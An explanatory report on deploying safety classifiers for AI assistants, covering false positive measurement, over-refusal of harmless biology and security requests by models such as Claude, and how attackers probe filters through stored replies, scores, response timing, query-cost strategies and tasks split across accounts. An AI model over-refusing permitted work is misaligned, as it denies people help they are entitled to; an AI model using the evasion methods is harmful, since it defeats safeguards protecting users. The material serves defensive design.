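A system that flags none of the 300 ordinary requests in BELLS-O could still have a false positive rate of 1%, or almost 10,000 false flags in a million requests. Waibl and colleagues repeated the test five times, but they used the same 300 requests, so the repeats don't show how the system handles others. Supporting a claimed rate of 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless requests with no false flags.

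Even a good classifier will often fail that test. If its true rate is 0.025%, half of the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 6,000 requests without a false flag. The operator should plan for a few mistakes and a larger sample:

| False flags in the test | Requests needed to support a limit of 1% | Requests needed to support a limit of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 6,000 |
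| 1 | 470 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 33,900 |

The operator should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding requests until the numbers look good will eventually find support for almost any claim. The calculation also assumes that the requests are a random sample of the traffic in question. Six thousand messages from 50 customers provide much less information than 6,000 from different people, and a sample from an English website gives no bound on the false positive rate for Russian customers.

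Reviewing a random sample of flags is enough to estimate the false positive rate on real traffic, without labeling every request. In the 0.05% example, the classifier flags about 1,450 of 1,000,000 requests. If a reviewer checked a random 200 of those flags and found that 68 were wrong, that would suggest about 490 false flags in total, or a rate of 0.05%. At four minutes per flag, the review would take a little over 13 hours.

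Misses are much harder to find this way. About 998,550 requests pass, and only 50 of them are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 passed requests to find one miss. The operator needs a separate set of known harmful requests to estimate the detection rate. Reviewing requests that scored just below the threshold also helps, because misses are likely to be more common there.

*Persona Guardrail* describes a cheaper way to check for both kinds of mistake. A stronger language model judges a sample of conversations without seeing the check's decisions. Independent reviewers then examine every case in which the two disagree. They also examine some in which the two agree, because both models can make the same mistake. An attack would also raise the block rate, so Uber waits for reviewers to investigate before attributing a rise to errors.

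### Using a second check

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but lets more harmful requests through. Adding a second check can lower the rate while letting fewer of those requests through than a higher threshold would. In Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a check that uses little compute passes only suspicious traffic to a more accurate one.

Suppose the first check flags 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Of the million requests in the example, 980 harmful and 49,950 harmless ones go to the second check. If that check confirms 97% of the harmful requests and clears 99% of the harmless ones, the system flags about 950 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Together, the two checks match the classifier with a 0.05% false positive rate from the start of the section, even though the first check would be unusable alone.

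A two-stage check also suits the blocking arrangement. With a 90 ms classifier followed by a language model that takes four seconds, about 95% of requests wait only 90 ms, and the average wait is about 0.3 seconds. Harmless users whose requests the first check flags wait just over four seconds, but most of them then get an answer.

The second check can't catch a harmful request that the first one passed, so the first threshold has to be low. The two checks also have to make different mistakes. If both classifiers react to the word "fake", the second will confirm the first one's false flag on the fraud victim's request, even if it correctly passes 99% of other harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on the main model's activations and a separate classifier agreed less closely on jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier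 worked better than combining the two classifiers.

The evidence that a second stage lowers the false positive rate is mixed. In *PGuard*, a first check flagged 0.215% of replies to Alpaca requests, and a slower model that reasons about each flagged reply reduced this to 0.056%, or 16 replies. In the study by Cunningham and colleagues, moving from one classifier to two stages hardly changed the refusal rate, which went from 0.038% to 0.036%, but it helped cut computation to less than a fifth. Their first stage let them avoid running a good classifier on everything, while the second stage in *PGuard* was more accurate than the first. An operator who wants fewer false positives needs a second stage that is more accurate than the first.

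### Running the check in shadow mode

In a shadow deployment, the classifier scores live requests, but its decisions don't affect users. The operator can log the scores and later calculate how many requests any threshold would have flagged. Unlike a benchmark, this measures the classifier on real traffic. Anthropic's 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment.

Shadow mode lowers the false positive rate only if someone uses the mistakes it reveals to improve the system. Uber, for example, expands the list of requests its assistant may answer to include legitimate kinds that its first policy left out. Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that they could reduce false positives by retraining a classifier with examples of the harmless topics it tended to block. The shop could do the same with fraud reports, then test the new version on reports it had kept out of the training data,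 since testing on the training reports would show only that the classifier had memorized them.

*Persona Guardrail* describes how Uber introduces each new policy. Uber first tests the policy on clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of real traffic, and a person reviews it. The policy then runs in shadow mode beside the active one, and staff study the requests on which the two disagree. If the results are good, Uber lets the new policy block requests in a small part of its traffic before using it everywhere. If something goes wrong, Uber keeps or restores the old policy.

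The limited rollout is necessary because shadow mode doesn't show how people react to being blocked. Customers have no blocked questions to reword, so the operator can't see whether a second attempt would also be flagged. Attackers have no reason to change their wording either, so the measured detection rate will be higher than it will be after blocking begins. If the service has no older check, every harmful request also reaches the main model during the trial. This may be acceptable for a few weeks if a shop assistant only writes text. An assistant that can issue refunds should keep its existing limits on the refund tool until the new check is active.

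## What wrongly flagged users lose, and how to reduce it

Shadow mode gives an operator one false positive rate for all traffic, but few users experience that rate. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and wrongly flags 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. If biologists send 1% of the requests and the classifier flags 5% of theirs, it flags only about 0.05% of everyone else's.

| | Harmless requests | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
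|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The biologists send one request in 100 but get half of the false flags. If flags are independent, a biologist who sends 20 requests a day has a 64% chance of at least one false flag that day, compared with 1% for anyone else.

A small group's false positive rate can be much higher than the overall rate. If the overall rate is *f* and a group sends a share *s* of the harmless requests, the group's own rate can be as high as *f*/*s*. In this example, the biologists' rate could have been as high as 10%. If a group sends one in 1,000 of the harmless requests, the classifier could flag every request from that group without raising the overall rate above 0.1%.

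An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a random sample of 300 requests would contain only about three from biologists. By the rule of three, the operator needs about 300 harmless requests from biologists, none of them flagged, to claim that their false-positive rate is below 1%. Finding that many by random sampling would take 30,000 requests, so it is much easier to ask some biologists for examples of their requests.

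People whose ordinary questions sound like misuse are most at risk of being wrongly flagged. Penetration testers routinely describe break-ins, and a patient who asks how much of her medicine is dangerous may use the same words as someone planning a poisoning.

### Dialects and languages

Some people can also be wrongly flagged more often because of how they write. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers for offensive language, so it may not carry over to filters for fraud or weapons.

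*How AI Fails* (2025) describes a test of a toxicity classifier on posts in African American English and standard American English. The false positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes, so adjusting the threshold between them wouldn't have closed the gap. The training data may be part of the cause. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human labellers called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

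Some of the measured gap between groups comes from which sentences the test includes. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. Comparing the same sentences across groups reduced the excess to 3.6 percentage points, and the true figure could be close to zero. Eight of the 13 false positives about Black people contained slurs that the group has reclaimed, so GLM was reacting mostly to particular words. An operator can fix this with better examples of how people use those words, but until then people who use them will still be wrongly flagged.

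A user's stated identity can affect a model's answers more than their dialect does. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared prompts that stated the user's background in a profile with prompts that only hinted at it through dialect. Google's Gemma-3 gave evasive answers to 28.6% of prompts when the profile described a Black user and 20.0% when it described a white user. For prompts in African American English without a profile, the rate was 5.3%, close to the 4.3% for the white comparison group. These evasions came from the model rather than a classifier, but they are a reason to keep customers' personal profiles out of a classifier's input unless the classifier needs them.

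Another model did treat the dialects differently. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.46% of prompts in African American English and 2.85% in standard American English, even after training meant to make it fairer.

There is less evidence about false positives affecting whole languages. One exception is that Oblakov and colleagues' classifier flagged harmless Russian requests because they were typed in the wrong keyboard layout, a mistake that English speakers on an English keyboard rarely make.

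An operator that audits its assistant for bias could easily miss this. Such audits usually score the text of the replies, and a polite stored sentence contains nothing offensive. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a common toxicity classifier flagged no refusals, and a language model used as a judge labelled about one refusal in 15 as a possible harm. The judge scored one reply at a time, so its scores couldn't show which group got more refusals. To detect the difference, the operator has to count fixed replies for each group.

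### The biology block on Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests. It expected many false positives but accepted them because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic gives two examples of why harmless and dangerous biology requests are hard to tell apart. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

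Over the next several weeks, Anthropic revised the written rules that define what the classifier should block. It added detailed exceptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. In Anthropic's tests, the version announced on August 7 cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

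The update most helped students, doctors, and people asking what a lab result means or what their symptoms suggest. Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and on August 27 Anthropic confirmed that biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to its Opus models. The 85% figure is therefore also an average across users with different experiences, and a virologist could have seen almost no change even if a patient stopped noticing the check.

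Fallback made such a broad block tolerable for two months, because a student who asked about cell division in Anthropic's apps still got an answer instead of a fixed reply. Fallback did little for a researcher who needed abilities that only Fable 5 had.

Outside tests show that the problem extends beyond Fable 5. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts written by experts. Models should refuse 398 of these when a general user asks, and answer the other 144. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more of the hazardous prompts than any other model, answered only 76.3%. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, so their refusals probably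 affect students as much as laboratory staff.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that made the test, now repeats it regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1. On October 29, Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts. A week later it answered 56.7%, or about 28 more of the 144, while its refusal rate for hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. The test overstates the problem for ordinary users because it deliberately includes many harmless questions about risky subjects, but it may be fairly realistic for people who work on those subjects.

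### What evaluators could not measure

Professional testers were among the first users to run into Fable 5's safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. It also reports a refusal rate of about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

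The testers could measure a blend of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, or Fable 5 with its refusals counted as failures, but they couldn't measure Fable 5 itself in the blocked subjects. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, wasn't publicly available. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 finished and 17.6% for those it handed over. This comparison doesn't solve the problem, because the tasks that triggered the classifiers may have been harder.

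When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score barely changed, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell by nearly 38 percentage points. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would have missed how much the safeguards reduced performance on those questions.

By November, the gap had nearly closed on at least one science benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes such differences to tasks where the safeguards intervened. It gives only the Mythos results for cybersecurity and protein design, so a security team still can't tell from that page how well Fable 5.2 would handle their work.

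### Flags from text the user did not write

A user can trigger a flag without typing anything suspicious, because checks like Fable's also cover files, search results and stored memories. In Anthropic's apps, a single flag moves the rest of the conversation to an Opus model unless the user switches back.

Suppose a customer of the electronics shop uploads a saved forum page and asks whether the refurbished phone it describes is a good buy. Further down the page, someone boasts about using fake receipts. The check flags the whole input, and the customer gets the stored reply. Rewording her harmless question won't help, and she may not have read the part of the page that caused the flag. A stored memory could be worse because it can enter every new conversation. If an assistant remembers that a user studies toxins, the classifier might flag her request for a dinner recipe.

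Security staff are often wrongly flagged because their job is to read what attackers have written. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude Code refused to explain how malware targeting its own users stole login tokens, citing Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic later published a list of uses that Fable 5's cyber classifiers should allow, including malware analysis and incident response.

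Someone else can also plant such text on purpose. If the shop's assistant reads product reviews before it answers, a rival could post a review that trips the filter, and every customer who asks about that laptop would get the fixed reply. The rival gains no forbidden information, but the shop loses sales. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that attackers can deliberately cause false positives and so deny people a service.

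The shop can reduce the harm to wrongly flagged customers by finding the item that triggered the flag. When an input is flagged, the system checks the customer's own message without the outside text, then checks each review or file separately. If only one review is flagged, the assistant can answer without it and tell the customer what it left out. Before calling the main model, the system should check the remaining text together, because an attacker could otherwise split a harmful request among several files that each seem harmless.

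### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". The chatbot ended the chat with the message "I'm unable to produce a response", The Independent reported. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. ZME Science counted at least six names besides Mayer's.

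This was an output block. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name and kept it out of responses. 404 Media describes chats ending whenever users put the name in a prompt, but an output block would cause this too if ChatGPT normally repeated the name in its answer.

OpenAI didn't explain why the names were on the list. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* concludes that OpenAI had hard-coded some of them to avoid legal threats. One was Brian Hood, about whom ChatGPT had generated false statements. Blocking his name stops ChatGPT from repeating those statements, but it also blocks every true statement about him and anyone else called Brian Hood.

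Blocking names can harm bystanders. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, according to *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, Kowatek's repost of an Ars Technica article. The article also notes that someone could have stopped ChatGPT from processing a website by adding a forbidden name to it.

After the fix, The Independent asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write "David Mayer", and the answer suggested privacy concerns and incomplete datasets. This was a guess, because a separate tool had blocked the name. OpenAI corrected the entry for that name within days, much faster than retraining a classifier, but the other names stayed blocked for the time being.

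### Appeals and retries

An appeal can give the user an answer that no automatic check would have allowed, but the answer arrives late. If the fraud victim from the earlier sections reports that she was wrongly flagged, a staff member can read her message and call her back.

Many reporting systems don't go that far. Anthropic's "Send feedback" button collects reports of wrongly blocked requests to improve the safeguards, so it mainly helps future users. Security professionals have a stronger option. In a letter to an applicant for verified access, Anthropic (2026) describes an escalation form for suspected false positives and promises that staff will review the specific block.

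As with any human review, an attacker can use appeals to talk a reviewer into approving a harmful request, or can flood the queue. If the operator retrains its classifier on users' reports of wrong flags, the attacker could also report correct flags as mistakes and gradually teach the classifier to pass harmful requests. The operator should have its own staff label each report before it enters the training data.

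Editing and retrying is faster and requires no staff time from the operator. Anthropic notes that editing the earlier message often helps when a user switches back to Fable. Editing works best when the user's choice of word triggered the flag. It does little for a virologist whose question has to mention viruses, and people who write in a dialect would have to switch to another variety of English.

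Retries help attackers most, because jailbreaks also rely on rewording. If each disguised version of a harmful request had an independent 10% chance of passing, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through. A sensible operator might allow a few retries and then offer an appeal, since an honest user will rarely need a tenth attempt.

### Verified access for professionals

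Verified access suits people who would otherwise get false flags every day. It matters particularly in cybersecurity, where, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its general models block most of the work. The expanded program has three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in detail:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
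|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis | Authorised penetration testing | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

To be verified, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm needs accreditation or other evidence of its work, and its access doesn't cover work for clients until Anthropic approves that separately. Approved users may still have some requests blocked. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the looser rules until it is back within the limit.

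Biologists had to wait longer. Anthropic had enrolled its first life-science participants by late August 2026, more than two months after Fable 5's launch, and its Life Sciences Verification Program was taking applications by November. Marshall and colleagues recommend similar levels of access for biology. Everyone would get answers to harmless questions, verified researchers would also get answers about methods with notable potential for misuse, and only specially vetted biosecurity staff would get the most dangerous information.

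Verification programs help people whose employers can vouch for them. A patient asking about a dangerous dose or a teenager learning about viruses has no credential to show. Anthropic's cyber program also excludes users on its free plan. An operator that relies on verification alone to fix false positives will not help these users.

A verified account is worth stealing because it removes much of the filter. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and replacement of API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. It also retains data, with some exceptions, to monitor for misuse. These measures do less against a legitimate user with bad intentions. A credential shows that someone is a scientist but not what their research is for. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological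 weapons.

### Second checks and narrower rules

A second check can give a wrongly flagged user an answer in the same turn, without her having to do anything. But it may do little for the users who are wrongly flagged most often. Suppose the service at the start of this section adds a second check that clears 99% of the false flags on ordinary users but only 20% of those on biologists. The number of false flags falls from 1,000 to 405, and the overall rate from 0.1% to 0.04%. The biologists' rate falls only from 5% to 4%, and they now receive 400 of the 405 remaining flags. The operator therefore has to test the second check specifically on the group with the highest rate of false flags.

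The shop could also give the second check information that the first one lacks. If the shop's records show an open fraud case for a customer, her message about a fake receipt is probably a report of fraud. The information should come from the shop's own database, because a forger can easily write "I'm a fraud victim" in his message. A second check also gives an attacker another way to reach the main model, since passing either check is enough, and one based only on his message may be easy to pass.

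Narrower rules can help everyone in a wrongly blocked category without requiring any action from them. Anthropic's biology update did this for health questions. Attackers will try to make harmful requests look like the new exceptions, so a narrower rule may let more harm through. SecureBio's results are encouraging for Opus 5.5, which answered many more harmless questions while its refusals of hazardous ones barely changed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on hazardous prompts instead. Its refusals of them rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July 2026, mostly because a separate filter began to block them, and it answered about as many harmless prompts as before.

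Neither result is guaranteed. Between early October and early November, Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while it answered only slightly more harmless ones. The biology test doesn't include jailbreaks, so it can't show whether a new exception is easy to exploit. Before narrowing a rule, an operator should also try known jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as the kind the change would permit.

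## Limiting what an attacker learns from the replies

Attackers run their own tests, and a fixed response makes the results easy to read. If the forger rewords his request and gets the electronics shop's stored sentence back, he knows the classifier flagged it, while any other reply means it probably didn't. A simple program could sort thousands of attempts by comparing each reply with the stored text.

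A refusal that a model writes itself is a noisier signal to an attacker than a fixed response. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, while changing the random seed and the setting that controls how much the wording varies. Another language model sorted the 70,080 responses, and the models' refusals were inconsistent.

With noise like this, an attacker has to send more requests. Suppose a model refuses one wording 70% of the time and another 60% of the time. The attacker would have to try each about 350 times to be reasonably sure that the second works better. If a classifier always gives identical text the same score, the attacker can learn its decision on each wording in one try.

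An attacker can still learn more from a model's own refusal than from a stored reply, because the refusal often includes a reason, which may hint at what to change. A stored reply shows clearly whether the request was flagged and, if the operator words it carefully, nothing else.

A pass is harder to interpret than a flag. If an image gets past a filter, the filter may have classified it as harmless, or the filter may read only text and never have received the image. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) acknowledges that when another company runs the filter, outside tests can't show which of these happened.

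### Category, score and response time

| What leaks | What it tells an attacker | Who has a legitimate use for it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Which side of the decision boundary the request fell on | The user, who otherwise can't reword or appeal |
| The category | Which check to work on | A harmless user looking for the right department; a developer's program |
| The score | Whether a change brought the request closer to passing | The operator's staff |
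| The response time | Whether the main model ran, and sometimes which check stopped the request | Nobody outside the company |

The category matters most in a system with several checks. *STACK* (2025), a study of attacks on such systems, found that attacks succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could work on each component separately, and 33% of the time when he had to prepare the attack on a stand-in system. Hiding which component blocked a request therefore seems to help, but a 33% success rate is still a serious problem.

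Showing the score helps an attacker even when every attempt fails. If the forger saw his scores fall from 0.94 to 0.86 to 0.82, he would know he was getting closer to the shop's threshold of 0.80. Without the scores, he sees only the same stored sentence three times. The shop can keep the score and category in its log and show the customer only a reference number, which staff can use to look them up if she appeals.

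Response time is harder to hide because fixed replies are fast. *Persona Guardrail* aims for 90% of its checks to finish within 100 milliseconds (ms), while the main model in the earlier example takes 800 ms to produce its first word. An attacker learns little more from the speed when the stored text already reveals the flag, but the speed does leak information if the operator has tried to disguise the flag or uses more than one check.

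In the two-stage check described earlier, a 90 ms classifier passes suspicious requests to a language model that takes four seconds. A request the classifier clears gets an answer in under a second, while one that it flags and the language model then clears gets an answer after almost five. The delay gives an attacker a crude score, because a slow answer means the classifier found the request suspicious.

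Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) used response times to work out how OpenAI's DALL·E image generators filtered requests. They concluded that DALL·E 2 relied on a list of blocked terms, while DALL·E 3 had a language model revise each prompt. When the security company Mindgard tests AI systems, it looks for similar signs, as well as changes in status codes and repeated stock replies.

*STACK* recommends having the main model write the refusals and sending every request through all the stages, even after an early one has flagged it. Either measure would defeat the purpose of a fixed-response path, because the main model would read the attacker's text. It is safer for the shop to hold its stored reply until 1,000 ms have passed. The reply then arrives about when an ordinary answer would start, and flagged customers wait an extra 0.8 seconds. Hiding the two-stage delay with a timer would make every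 customer wait almost five seconds, so the shop would do better to find a faster second check or accept the leak.

### The theory of learning by queries

Spam filters raised the same problem two decades ago. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, imagine an attacker who starts with one message that the classifier flags and one that it passes. He can submit any other message and see the yes-or-no result. Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier flags message *x* and 0 if it passes it. Let *a*(*x*) be what the attacker loses by sending *x* instead of the message he would have liked to send. For a spammer, every changed word might cost one unit because it weakens the sales pitch. He wants to find

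min *a*(*x*) over all *x* with *c*(*x*) = 0,

or at least to come within a fixed factor of it. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable if he can always do this with a reasonable number of queries, meaning one that grows only polynomially with the number of features (for example, the words that a filter looks for).

An attacker needs only one message that avoids being flagged and still achieves his purpose, which is much easier than mapping the whole decision boundary.

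Lowd and Meek proved results for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. If the features can take any value, the attacker can get as close as he likes to the smallest change that evades the classifier. If each feature records only whether a word is present, even finding out whether a given word can ever change the result is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. But if every change counts equally, he can still find a message that evades the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the approach to a broader family of classifiers, again without mapping the boundary.

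Some classifiers reveal little to an attacker who probes them. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes exactly two messages. An attacker who knows only the less useful of the two can find the other only by luck or by an exponentially long search. A system that permits a short list of requests and rejects everything else is closer to this case than a filter that screens for harm.

They also ran simulated attacks on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common words to add or remove, the median attack took about 10,000 queries and 12 word changes against one filter, and about 25,000 queries and 34 word changes against the other. In 16% of runs against one kind of filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not begin because the attacker found no word that made a difference.

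These guarantees don't carry over to a classifier built on a language model, which isn't linear. The query counts don't carry over either, as they come from an algorithm that Lowd and Meek designed to be easy to analyse rather than fast. But according to the UK AI Security Institute, yes-or-no feedback has been enough to defeat text classifiers deployed by leading AI companies.

### Pricing an attack

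The number of queries matters less than what they cost. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a flagged query can cost an attacker far more than an ordinary one, because it may get his account restricted or closed. They calculate the cost of an attack as

cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × penalty.

One attack in their image tests needed 1,752 queries, of which the classifier flagged 953. At a hypothetical $0.01 per query with no penalty for flags, the attack would cost $17.52. A penalty of $1 per flag would add $953, bringing the total to $970.52, about 55 times as much for the same queries.

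The attacker can respond by avoiding flags. The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. In a building with 1,000 floors, someone with plenty of eggs can halve the range with each drop and finish in about ten drops, breaking perhaps five eggs. Someone with a single egg has to go up one floor at a time from the bottom, which may take hundreds of drops. Debenedetti and colleagues treated flags as broken eggs and redesigned several attacks to trigger fewer of them, even if that meant sending more requests. The table applies the same hypothetical prices to two of these attacks.

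| Attack on an image classifier | Total queries | Flagged | Cost with no penalty | Cost with a $1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research classifier, original attack | 1,752 | 953 | $17.52 | $970.52 |
| Research classifier, redesigned attack | about 1,134,000 | about 611 | about $11,340 | about $11,950 |
| Commercial detector, original attack | 225 | 172 | $2.25 | $174.25 |
| Commercial detector, redesigned attack | 311 | 79 | $3.11 | $82.11 |

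The redesign halves the cost against the commercial detector once there is a penalty. Against the research classifier, it avoids about a third of the flags but needs more than a million extra queries, so it would save money only if the penalty were above roughly $33.

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) refined the 2023 redesign, which counts only flagged queries, although unflagged ones usually use up an attacker's resources too. On the social network X, for example, 100 flagged posts might get ten accounts suspended, while the million unflagged posts that go with them would require about 400 accounts, because X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day. The 2025 method lets the attacker give flagged and unflagged queries any relative weight and adjusts the search to match. If a flagged query counts 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, the weighted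 total for the ordinary halving search is about 2.5 times as high as for the new method. A penalty for flags therefore works best together with a cap on all requests, so that an attacker who avoids flags by sending more unflagged requests runs into the cap.

The image figures are only illustrative for text. An attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to notice, and can measure how much the image differs from the original. With text, the attacker has to change whole characters or words, and changing one word may alter the meaning. Salmani and colleagues name this as an obstacle to applying their method to language models. An attack on an image also succeeds once the classifier passes the image, whereas an altered request still has to get a useful answer from the main model.

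For text, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, costs from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. The testers found none for the two strongest models. The estimates are for an attacker who makes little effort and cover all of a model's safeguards, not only its classifiers.

### Who pays the penalty

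If refused requests are free, an attacker pays only for the queries that pass. In the example above, that would be 799 queries, or $7.99 instead of $17.52. Anthropic charges for refusals that concern biology, rival AI models or internal reasoning, which removes the saving in those cases.

The charge for a short refused request is small. Anthropic's sample refusal has 412 input tokens, which would cost about 0.4 cents at Fable 5.1's price, so 953 such refusals would cost less than $4. The attacker pays this base cost but no additional penalty.

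The earlier example of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, shows why Anthropic charges for flagged requests only where false positives are rare. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, a $1 charge per flag would take $950 from people with harmful requests and $4,995 from people with harmless ones. At 0.05%, harmless users would pay about $500. Even then, a virologist whose questions Fable keeps declining would pay far more than most other harmless users.

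Other penalties divide the burden differently. The table compares an ordinary user and a biologist, who each send 20 harmless requests a day, with an attacker who needs 1,752 queries, as in the image test. As in the previous section, the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of the ordinary user's requests and 5% of the biologist's.

| | Ordinary user | Biologist | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | One in 100 days | One a day | 953 |
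| $1 charge per flag | About $4 a year | $365 a year | $953 |
| Limit of ten flags a day | Almost never reached | Almost never reached | 96 days, or 96 accounts |
| Suspension after seven flags | Every two years | Every week | 137 accounts |

The daily limit looks best here. Neither harmless user would notice it, but the attacker would have to wait three months or open many accounts. It would still get in the way of a biologist who runs an AI agent, because an agent making 500 requests a day at the same error rate would collect ten flags by midday. Anthropic's ordinary rate limits also count refused requests, so a wrongly flagged user loses part of her allowance too.

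Suspension is the harshest penalty for the biologist if flags never expire. Debenedetti and colleagues cite a rule at Meta, the owner of Facebook, that stops an account from posting for a day after seven violations. Under such a rule, the original attack on the commercial detector would need about 25 accounts, and the redesigned attack about 12. An operator could count only recent flags and have a person review them before closing an account.

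Both limits depend on what a new account costs. If the attacker can get one for ten cents, 137 suspensions cost him less than $14. If each account requires a payment card or phone number that costs him $5 to obtain, the same suspensions cost him $685. But this requirement also creates false positives, because it shuts out harmless people who don't have a card or phone of their own.

### Linking related requests

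Probing produces many similar requests, which an operator may notice even if no single request stands out. The UK AI Security Institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across batches of traffic, because checks on single interactions are hard to make strong enough.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a defence that limits what an attacker can learn within a session. It looks for users trying to extract an assistant's hidden instructions by scoring each query and linking it to related ones. When there is little history, it relies mostly on the scores of single queries. Once a linked group looks like an attack, it answers every later query in the session with a fixed refusal, such as "Request denied due to safety policy." Because AdvGuard works per session, an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts gives it less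 to link.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, send them from accounts the service can't connect, and combine the answers elsewhere. It tested ten defences on 91 tasks, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of information or code. Each defence was allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten reliably stopped the attacks within those limits. An attacker who learned from the yes-or-no blocking decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan.

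Detecting a task divided among several accounts is harder than detecting someone who probes a classifier, because a prober's requests tend to resemble each other, while the pieces of a divided task may have nothing in common. But a prober's accounts may be just as difficult to connect, and similar requests don't prove that one person sent them. Thirty students with the same chemistry assignment will send near-identical questions from thirty accounts, and a defence that treats them as one suspect will block the whole class. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defender needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

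### Adding randomness

An operator could make the decisions less reliable by adding random errors. Lowd and Meek left open how well their kind of attack would work against a noisy classifier, but simple arithmetic suggests that noise would do the service considerable harm. Suppose the shop's system reverses 10% of its decisions at random. The attacker can send each attempt three times and go with the majority, which triples his requests but reduces his errors to 2.8%. The service with a million requests would wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless ones instead of 500.

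Limiting the noise to scores close to the threshold would spare most harmless users. But if a harmful request in that band has a one-in-ten chance of passing, an attacker who sends it seven times is more likely than not to get through. The system can prevent this by always giving the same text the same result, although each rewording still gives the attacker another chance.

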